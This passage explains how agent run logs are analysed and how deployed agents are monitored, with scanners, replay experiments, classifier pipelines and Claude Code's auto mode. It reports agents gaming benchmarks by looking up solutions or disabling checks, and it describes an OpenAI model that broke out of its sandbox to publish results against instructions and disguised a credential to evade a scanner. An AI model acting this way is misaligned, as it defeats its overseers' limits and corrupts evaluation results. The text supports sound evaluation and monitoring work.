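The shop needs the 20 restarts with the old policy because some runs recover without help. In the three that went right, the model may have read the date on the file and looked for a newer one. If the shop had compared the 18 successes with the single original failure, it would have credited the new policy with 90 percentage points instead of 75.

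*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this comparison into a benchmark. A model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action. The agent then continues the run five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. When the agent continued from randomly chosen steps with nothing changed, it still succeeded 27.7% of the time. A test without this comparison would have counted all of those successes as repairs.

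In one case, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries and the agent sent an incomplete email. With a better email, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five after the original, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model identified the refund one step earlier as the error and proposed a different amount. With that amount, the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes in five when it repeated its original refund, a drop of 60 percentage points.

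The refund experiment supports a causal claim because the two groups differed only in the policy text. From this point in this run, with this model, the current policy makes a correct refund much more likely. The experiment doesn't show why the agent found the old file, so we can't tell from it whether the agent or the shop was to blame. All forty restarts also came from one run on one ticket, so they show very little about how often old policies cause wrong refunds elsewhere.

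It also doesn't show which part of the text mattered. The current policy has different amounts, but it might also be shorter or clearer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list inserting text of equal length as one way to control for this kind of difference. The shop could also give the agent the old document with only the amounts corrected.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also distinguish between changing what the agent sees and changing the world. The edit replaces the policy in the agent's text but leaves the old file on the server, so an agent that opened the file again would get the old version. The experiment measures the direct effect of showing the agent the right text. To estimate what would happen if the shop had replaced the file beforehand, the engineer would also have to change the file and restart the run from a point before the agent reads it.

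Finally, the old policy may be one of several causes, since the agent could also have checked the date before paying. For failures that need two things to go wrong, Shah's system, Causal Agent Replay, holds different combinations of steps as they were and redraws the model's decisions at the others. It then averages how much each step adds to the chance of failure (its Shapley value). In a small artificial example with two equally responsible steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total of about 0.91. Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples.

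Causal Agent Replay can also search for the cause without an edit. For each step, it redraws the model's decision and lets the run continue from there. Redrawing an early decision also redraws all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference to the outcome. This method would probably miss the cause of the wrong refund. If the old policy was the only copy the agent could find, the agent could still read the same file however many times its decisions were redrawn. The system can also replace a tool result, but someone first has to suspect that result.

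### Whether replay repairs more than another attempt

An agent that fails may succeed if it tries again, so a repair method has to do better than a plain retry. Luan and colleagues compared several methods on their 536 failed runs. Their own method, SymTrace, uses rules and a judging model to find a step with visible symptoms, such as breaking an instruction or repeating earlier work. It then rebuilds the run up to that step, adds an instruction suited to the symptom and lets the agents continue.

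| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at a suspicious step, with an instruction | 1 | 20.15% |
| Begin again without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Begin again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Begin again with another agent's criticism | 3 | 3.73% |
| Restart at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Restart at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

Replaying failed runs from a chosen step with an added instruction repaired almost three times as many failures as rerunning them from the start, with a third of the attempts. About four in five failures still remained. Restarting at a random step did no better than the weakest of the full reruns, so replay alone was not enough. The researchers didn't test the choice of step and the added instruction separately, so either could account for most of the gain. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

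Canale and Soulis report higher figures on 62 failures that another attempt seldom fixed. Replacement actions from Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points over the agents' original actions, but the differences among the 13 models tested were not statistically significant. These results can't be compared directly with those of Luan and colleagues because the tasks, agents and scoring methods differ. Both studies suggest that a well-chosen change at one step can repair failures that another attempt usually won't.

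Rerunning a task can also turn a success into a failure. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. Some reruns also succeeded by luck. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages the agents opened didn't contain the data. With two of the methods, the agents correctly reported that they couldn't answer. In the unguided rerun, they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the benchmark marked the failure as repaired.

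## Shared collections of runs and how to search them

Replaying the refund run can show that the old policy caused one wrong payment. To find out how many other customers received the wrong amount, the shop has to search its other runs. Researchers who test agents also need to search runs, and some now put theirs in shared catalogues where others can read and compare them.

### What a catalogue entry has to contain

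A transcript shows what an agent did but often leaves out the conditions it worked under. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a complete log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, the harness's tools and settings, and any system prompt. The execution is the loop of model output, tool calls, results and errors. The outputs include the final answer and the grader's input, rubric and decision, because graders make mistakes. For example, a scoring bug in one set of tasks led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

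A catalogue adds fields for filtering and comparison. Harbor, the program people use to run the Terminal-Bench tests of command-line work, has a public list of jobs. Two of Harbor's rows cover the same task, which involves a statistical sampling method:

| Field | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and version | Claude Code 2.1.123 | Codex 0.125.0 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
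| Trials | 5 | 5 |
| Score | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Time | 15 min 1 s | 8 min 43 s |
| Error | Time-out | None |
| Cost | $4.60 | $13.73 |

GPT-5.5 scored higher on this task, but the other fields show that it cost three times as much and that Opus 4.7 ran into a time limit. The rows also use different harnesses, so they can't show whether the model or the harness caused the difference in scores.

The harness can matter a lot. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. Claude 5 Fable scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead when each model runs in its maker's harness and slightly behind when both use Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so neither gap shows which model is better.

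Settings and task versions matter for the same reason. In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted results with altered time limits, and Terminal-Bench (2025) replaced the company's score with a footnote until it resubmitted. Terminal-Bench also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8 for version 4.0, so a score without a version number could refer to different sets of tasks.

A model's name may not identify the exact version that produced a run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice and kept the same name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, could also serve copies of a model with different numerical precision under one name. A catalogue should therefore record the date and provider of each run, although outsiders still can't rerun a model that its provider has withdrawn.

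Some catalogues also include labels, which can be wrong. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) collects runs in which agents cheat or deliberately underperform, along with ordinary runs for comparison. People reviewed 2,690 of the runs and found such behaviour in 1,676. METR believes the other 8,229 runs, which were not reviewed, are harmless, but estimates that about 490 of them (6%) are mislabelled. Anyone who used the unreviewed runs as clean examples would count some of a scanner's correct detections as false alarms. METR reports its own monitoring results only on the reviewed runs.

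### Building a scanner step by step

Inspect Scout is an open-source library for searching transcripts with scanners, which are rules or prompted models that read a transcript and return a label or score. UK AISI built it with the company Meridian Labs, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use it, with a worked example. In the example, agents had done unexpectedly badly on computer security challenges, and the researchers wanted to know whether the scores reflected the agents' ability.

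**Preparing the logs.** The researchers removed empty and unfinished runs, gave the fields consistent names and put 1,247 transcripts from four models into a database. How to clean the logs depends on the research question. Someone studying why agents crash or run out of time would lose the most useful evidence by deleting unfinished runs.

The next step is to read a sample of runs. Dubois and colleagues recommend including runs that came close to a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had declined to do something it called "too dangerous", or had given up halfway. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more refusals but missed others that used different words.

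This turned a vague question about whether to trust the scores into a specific one, which was how often the agents had refused.

**Writing the scanner.** The researchers wrote a prompt that asks a model to sort each run into one of four categories:

- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent objects but still makes real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it never attempts the task

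Dubois and colleagues tried the prompt on 10 transcripts and then on 10 more. Sometimes the scanner started working on the security challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its job in the prompt. They also advise asking the scanner for an explanation before the label and for the numbers of the supporting messages, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

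**Checking it against human labels.** A researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand for comparison with the scanner's answers. On the simple question of whether the agent refused, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines two kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of refusals found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of refusals missed. A perfect scanner scores 1. With all four categories, the scanner agreed with the human label 99.0% of the time.

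Those figures are probably higher than most scanners would achieve, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and only one person labelled them. After reviewing the results, the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that wrongly declare a challenge unsolvable, then tested the scanner on the same validation set again. A fresh set would have been a fairer test of the new wording. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attributes the scores to Sonnet 4. This discrepancy matters because Dubois and colleagues say that a scanner needs to be validated again whenever its model changes.

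Scout scans up to 25 transcripts at once by default and can resume an interrupted scan, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. A user can also close a scan and ignore any transcripts that produced errors. If those are mostly the longest ones, the final count will omit the runs where agents struggled most.

Cost limits how many questions people can ask. In UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, one scanner cost about £30 to run on 90 transcripts. At that price, scanning all 6,390 transcripts in the study would cost about £2,100 per question. The true figure would probably be lower, because the 90 were failed attempts that had used their whole token budget. UK AISI got more reliable results when its scanner read one message at a time instead of the whole transcript. The refusal scanner couldn't work that way, because a single message can't show whether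 an agent that refused at first later did the task.

### Searching and grouping runs with Docent

Docent, a tool from the non-profit research lab Transluce, is more useful when users don't yet know what to scan for. The user asks a coding agent a question in ordinary language, and the agent writes a program that, according to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, has two main kinds of step. A *query step* filters, counts or groups runs with a read-only version of SQL, the standard database language. A *reading step* sends each row of a query's results to a language model in a separate call.

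A plan for the shop, modelled on Transluce's own example, might go as follows:

1. A query selects 100 runs in which the agent sent a refund.
2. A model reads each run separately and summarises any mistake, which takes 100 calls.
3. A query gathers the 100 summaries into a single row.
4. A model reads that row in one call and sorts the mistakes into five to ten groups.

The first groups might be too broad to act on. If one was "wrong amount", the shop could keep dividing it until "used an old policy" appeared as its own group. The shop could then write a *rubric*, a detailed description of the fault, have a model apply it to every run, and compare the results with labels from employees. A query could count the matches by month or by policy version.

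Docent saves the results of each step, so adding a step doesn't rerun the earlier ones. The user can require approval before any reading step runs. Each query covers one collection and returns at most 10,000 rows. By default, the model in a reading step receives the messages but not the metadata. If the shop stores the policy's version only as metadata, the model won't receive it unless the plan includes that field.

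The finished report cites the material behind each claim, but Transluce notes that a step can cite only what it received directly. In the plan above, the last step receives summaries, so it can cite those but not the transcripts. If a summary is wrong, the grouping will be wrong too, and someone has to go back to step 2 to find the error.

Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two runs is likely to report a difference even if there is none. It recommends measuring the same thing separately in each run, such as how long the agent spent reading files, and then comparing the numbers. A direct comparison is still a good way to come up with ideas to test.

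### What the scores had hidden

UK AISI's study covered nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 security tasks. One model, which the study calls B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. Those attempts were each about 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were a variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this text with the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted the refused attempts as ordinary failures, although they give almost no evidence of whether B4 could have done the tasks. The problem was visible in a chart of transcript lengths, so the researchers didn't need a language model to find it.

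Cheating, by contrast, makes a score too high. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes how it searched its old test logs for cheating in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three models read each transcript together with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each model rated its confidence that cheating had occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every successful case.

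The cheating took several forms. On the Cybench security challenges, CAISI found that GPT-5 used a solution from the internet in three instances and o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed the tests in 5 of 498 tasks without properly fixing the software, in one case by disabling the failing check. On CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server, but GPT-4o kept sending one server random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this.

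Five tasks out of 498 is 1%, so this cheating barely changed o4-mini's score on that benchmark, although CAISI acknowledges that its scanner may have missed cases. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing had guessed the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and every guess was wrong. Scores don't show this, because an agent that guesses wrongly gets the same zero as one that tries honestly and fails.

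The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ranks agents and publishes all the logs of their runs. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They used Docent to check 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks against rubrics. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had hit an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online, and in flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. The researchers note that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that harmlessly declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details.

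The logs also revealed that a harness supplied with tau-bench's airline tasks mistakenly included real test questions among its worked examples. The researchers discarded those results after paying for the runs. They checked the scanner by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. This check shows how many detections were false but not how many cases the scanner missed, so figures such as the eight answer look-ups are better treated as minimums.

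Kirgis and colleagues later studied the airline set and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had made good agents look unreliable. The benchmark's strictest measure, which requires an agent to succeed on all five attempts at a task, understated what the agents could do by nearly 50%.

Docent also helped explain why a newer model did worse than an older one. Transluce reports on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench with the same harness. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older model, and the system prompt did not mention a time limit. Transluce concludes that the drop came from time-outs and not from performance.

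The newer model had 20 percentage points more time-outs, which would account for the whole gap if about a third of those extra runs would otherwise have succeeded. But the agent may have run out of time because it was stuck, and finishing on time is part of what the benchmark measures. A rerun with a longer limit, or with the limit stated in the prompt, would test the explanation. Transluce describes a similar test in an earlier case. Docent had revealed that GPT-4o was calling software packages missing from its test environment, and installing them raised its score on the InterCode benchmark from 68.6% to 78%.

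### Correcting a scanner's count

A scanner's count is not the number of runs with the problem, because the scanner misses some and wrongly flags others. Let p be the true share of runs with the problem. Let s be the scanner's *sensitivity*, the share of those runs that it flags, and a its *false-positive rate*, the share of clean runs that it flags by mistake. The share of all runs that it flags is then

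f = s × p + a × (1 − p)

which gives

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

If the shop's scanner flags 3% of runs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true share is

(0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.02 / 0.79 ≈ 2.5%

In 10,000 runs, about 253 would have the problem. The scanner would flag 203 of them and miss 50, and it would also flag 97 clean runs. The total of 300 flagged runs is fairly close to 253, but only because the missed runs partly offset the clean runs flagged by mistake. About a third of the flagged runs are clean, which matters to anyone who plans to contact the customers whose runs were flagged.

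When a problem is rare, the estimate of how common it is depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate were 2% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall to 1.3%, and at 3% it would be zero. Measuring the rate takes a lot of clean runs. If the shop checks 100 clean runs and the scanner wrongly flags one, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 3.5%. A 1% false-positive rate would produce almost 5 million false alarms across 481 million transcripts, the number Anthropic scanned in 2026.

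Missed cases are even harder to measure. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the runs that the scanner did not flag. In the example, about 50 of the 9,700 unflagged runs have the problem, so someone who reads 200 unflagged runs should expect to find one and has about a 35% chance of finding none. It is more efficient to first run a broader check that takes less compute, such as listing every run that opened an old policy file, and then read the runs it finds.

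The correction also assumes that the scanner makes errors at the same rates in the new runs as in the validation set. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* partly checks this assumption. Its scanner looked for coding agents that weaken monitoring or review without permission. It reported severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 transcripts from a public collection, but in 0.0% of 3,671 transcripts from Transluce's own staff. A false-positive rate of 1% would have produced about 37 mistaken flags in the staff transcripts, so the scanner's rate on them must be far lower. That makes the 1.9% more believable, though the public transcripts could contain situations that confuse the scanner and that the staff transcripts lacked.

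### Turning a production run into a test

Scout can read transcripts from Inspect, Claude Code, and platforms that companies use to trace deployed agents, including Arize Phoenix, LangSmith, Logfire, MLflow and W&B Weave. A scanner written for research can therefore search last week's customer cases if the traces include message content. The shop would still have to validate the scanner on its own runs, because one that works well on security challenges may do badly on refund requests.

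Once the scanner finds a bad run, the shop can turn it into a test:

1. Save the starting conditions, which here are the ticket, the order, both versions of the policy, the date, the model and the harness version.
2. Replace the customer's personal details with invented ones.
3. Set up a copy of the shop's systems with a dummy payment service.
4. Decide what counts as success, such as a payment of the right amount.
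5. Run the unrepaired agent several times to confirm that it fails, then run the repaired one.

A person has to do the fourth step, because the recorded run only shows what went wrong. If the agent could find only the old policy, the right response may have been to ask an employee and pay nothing. The test should check the dummy payment service rather than the agent's closing message, and accept any sensible way of reaching the right result.

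Several attempts are necessary because a faulty agent sometimes succeeds, as the refund agent did in 3 of the 20 invented restarts with the old policy. An unrepaired agent with that success rate would pass a single attempt about 15% of the time, but three in a row only about 0.3%.

Unlike Chronicle's cut-point tests, this kind of test uses a live model, so it can show whether the agent now makes a better decision. The test can also reuse the original scanner, since Inspect can use a Scout scanner to score an evaluation and save the result with the other scores, according to UK AISI. A scanner could check whether the agent looked at the policy's date, which the amount alone doesn't prove.

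Terminal-Bench drops tasks that all the latest models solve on every attempt, because those tasks no longer distinguish between models. A company should keep its tests even when the agent always passes, because they are meant to catch old faults if a new model or prompt brings them back.

### What keeps organisations from sharing runs

Public collections of agent runs have grown. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, and SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs along with scores. Most of these runs come from tests. Runs from deployed agents contain customers' personal data and business secrets, so companies have good reason to keep them private.

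Test runs can be sensitive as well. A transcript of a successful run contains the solution, and CAISI's Cybench results show that agents will look up solutions when they can. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public. Evaluators respond by withholding some information. CAISI uses some private tasks. UK AISI withheld its system prompt because it feared the prompt could affect future tests, and it did not name the nine models in its study. UK AISI reports that one model refused a third of its tasks, but because the model is unnamed, other researchers can't check whether it also refused in their own tests.

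Contracts also limit sharing. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. An outside evaluator may therefore be able to read the most important runs but not be allowed to share them.

Organisations have found it easier to share methods than runs. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI contributed lessons from its own reviews to the Scout paper, which also has authors from METR, RAND and several other institutions. With common methods, two groups could run the same scanner on their private collections and publish only the rates. For a fair comparison, each group would also have to publish the scanner's error rates on its own data.

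Reviewers who have access to a collection of runs may still be unable to review it thoroughly. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) describes an investigation of an attack by AI agents. METR received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the analysis, and it warns that the delegated work was often unreliable. The data also left out a small part of the agents' activity.

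## Using the same tools to watch deployed agents

The shop can also run the scanner it wrote for last month's refunds on today's, while there is still time to stop some of them. AI developers already rely on monitors of this kind. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main way developers oversee the agents they run internally.

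### What carries over from research

Much of a research scanner works on live runs without changes. If the deployed agent's spans use the same attribute names as those from test runs, the scanner can find the messages and tool calls in both. The scanner's prompt already describes the fault, and developers can use the labelled examples to retest the scanner whenever someone changes its underlying model. Anyone who receives an alarm can open the run in the same viewer researchers use.

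But a live run is unfinished, and some labels make no sense halfway through. The refusal scanner that Dubois and colleagues built separates agents that object but still make progress from agents that never attempt the task. After ten steps, nobody can tell which kind an agent will turn out to be. The examples also need new labels, because the refund run went wrong as a whole but there was nothing to find at step 2. To test a live monitor, the shop should cut each labelled run at the points where the monitor would judge it, and label each piece by what a careful reader could have known at that point.

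Judging a run many times also produces more false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags a clean step with probability a, and its mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 1%, this is 11% for the twelve-span refund run and 63% for a 100-step run. The real figure is usually lower because a monitor that misreads something once will often misread it again. Even so, a scanner that does well on finished transcripts can be unusable when run on every step.

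A live monitor also has no correct answers to check the agent's work against. When CAISI searched its old test logs for cheating, it gave its models the intended solution to each task. The shop has no list of correct refunds, because deciding them is the agent's job. The monitor has to look for indirect signs, such as the date on a policy, or compare what the agent is doing with what someone asked it to do.

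Finally, alarms about live runs require a quick response, whereas researchers can let a scan run overnight and discuss the results the next day. A person or program must have the authority to stop the agent, and there must be a plan for the half-finished job. If the monitor pauses the refund agent after the payment but before the email, the customer has the wrong amount of money and no explanation.

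The monitor's model may need replacing as agents improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on an extra task alongside an ordinary one, while another model reviewed their actions and tried to detect the extra task. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the agent's model was relative to the monitor's, so a company that upgrades its agent should test its monitor again.

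### Offline, live and blocking monitors

An *offline monitor* reads runs after the agent has acted. A *live monitor* reads a run in progress and can alert someone or pause the run, but the agent keeps working while the monitor is processing the run. With a *blocking monitor*, the harness waits for the monitor's verdict before it carries out a tool call.

| | Offline | Live | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
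| Verdict arrives | Minutes to weeks after the run | Seconds to minutes after the step | Before the tool call runs |
| Delay for the agent | None | None, unless the monitor pauses it | One verdict per call covered |
| Cost | Lowest, since one reading per run is enough and the operator can sample | Higher, since the monitor rereads a growing run | Depends on how many calls need a verdict |
| A false alarm means | Someone reads a harmless run | A harmless run stops until someone restarts it | The agent tries another way or asks |
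| Can prevent | The same fault in later runs | Later steps of the same run | The action itself |

An offline monitor that runs every night would find the wrong refund a few hours too late to help that customer, but it may help later ones. A live monitor has to deliver its warning within the twelve seconds between the policy read and the payment. A blocking monitor removes that deadline because the harness holds the payment until the verdict arrives, so a slow verdict only delays the run. If each verdict takes 2 seconds and the harness waits for one before all five tool calls, the 27-second run takes 37 seconds. If it waits only before the payment and the email, the run takes 31 seconds.

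Offline monitors can be slower and more thorough, so companies tend to combine them with faster ones. In October 2024, Anthropic was planning to back real-time classifiers (models that sort input into categories, such as harmful and harmless) with slower ones. A model that was cheap to run would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. The plan was aimed at people misusing a chatbot, but by 2026 the company was applying a similar design to its own agents.

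Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. After models reached real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to break out of a test environment, then blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also put a similar classifier into some of its training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it. If being caught lowers the reward during training, a model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

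### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 100,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will then raise

0.90 × 10 = 9 true alarms

0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the monitor classifies about 99% of all runs correctly. The cause is the low *base rate*, the share of runs that are harmful. If 1,000 of the 100,000 runs were harmful, the same monitor would raise 900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be real.

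A better first monitor would help, but it would be hard to cut its false alarms to 0.01% and still catch nine in ten bad runs with one quick reading. A second stage is easier to build. It reads only the 1,009 flagged runs, so it could cost a hundred times as much per run as the first stage and the total bill would only about double. It can use a stronger model, read each run in full and look up facts that the first stage didn't have.

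The second stage will also discard some true alarms. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the second stage of the company's offline monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases discards most of the true ones. The table applies that factor to the invented service.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
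|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With a second stage that keeps every true alarm | 9 | 5.4 | 62% |
| With a second stage that loses five of the nine | 4 | 5.4 | 43% |

Reviewers checking 50 runs a week would need twenty weeks for the alarms in the first row and less than two days for those in either of the others. The last row could be a reasonable trade-off if the harmful runs resemble each other, because catching four would reveal the problem, but a bad one if each were a separate disaster. Mowshowitz worries that the missed runs may follow a pattern, in which case reviewers might never see one kind of harmful run.

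People make mistakes at the last stage too, and reviewers who have seen many false alarms have some reason to expect another. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked its users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see too many prompts stop reading them closely. Auto mode hands the decision to a blocking monitor. It works like this:

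1. If a tool can only read or search, or if one of the user's own narrow rules allows the call, the harness runs it at once.
2. The harness also allows edits to files inside the project, because people can review those later through version control.
3. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. Its first stage answers with a single token, under instructions to block when in doubt.
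4. If the first stage blocks the call, a second stage reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage blocks it too, the harness returns the refusal to Claude with the reason, and Claude looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over. If no user is present, the harness ends the process.

Auto mode sets aside any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier. The classifier also checks work before Claude hands it to a sub-agent, while it can still compare the instructions with what the user wrote. This is necessary because a sub-agent's instructions come from the main agent but look like a user's request.

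The classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's text so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When the developers put both back, the classifier was worse at catching an agent that oversteps its instructions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

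This design would not have stopped the wrong refund. The classifier would receive the payment request but not the old policy, because the policy is a tool result, so it would have no basis for flagging the amount. The design works better for actions that are suspicious regardless of what led to them, such as sending passwords to an outside website. For the refund, a simple rule inside the payment tool that compares policy versions would be more reliable and take less compute.

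Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its staff, on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and on artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data theft missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions. The 17% miss rate comes from nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

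At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 judged calls has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block, if the mistakes are independent. Users can tolerate this because a wrongful block usually leads to only one retry. A monitor that stopped the whole run or called a person each time would need a much lower false-alarm rate.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only 6 cases the tester refused a command that auto mode had allowed. Testers also refused less often as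 a session went on, from about 17% of the commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so engineers protecting their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it fits the behaviour of ordinary users, who by then were approving 97% of requests.

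Evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode, perhaps partly according to how risky the work was, and because a model did the grading.

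Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, no planted instructions succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without a classifier, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

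Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the effect on cost and delay as small but gives no figures. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which seems right given the 17%.

### OpenAI's long-running model

A monitor that judges one call at a time can miss a plan made of harmless-looking calls. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2026 with a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes what happened when a limited number of employees began to use the model.

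In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the workplace chat service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it and later used the method in record-breaking entries.

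In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it recognised a login credential in the request. The model then disguised the credential, explaining both to the user and in its reasoning that it wanted to get past the scanner.

A person reading that transcript from the beginning would have spotted the problem immediately. The scanner checked for one pattern in one request, and the second request didn't contain that pattern. OpenAI concluded that a monitor must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

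The company paused internal use of the model and made four changes. It turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model, which it found tended to forget instructions over long runs, to remember them better. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a live monitor that reads the whole run so far and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false.

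OpenAI's account doesn't give the cost of this monitor, but rereading a long run can be expensive. A monitor that rereads a 1,000-step run at every step can read about a gigabyte of text, similar to what a recorder stores if it saves every request in full. At roughly four bytes per token and an assumed $2 per million tokens, that is about $500 for one run. Rereading every 50 steps would cost about $10, but the model could then take 49 steps unchecked. Caching would lower both costs. A sensible compromise would be to read the whole run only at intervals and before any action that is hard to undo.

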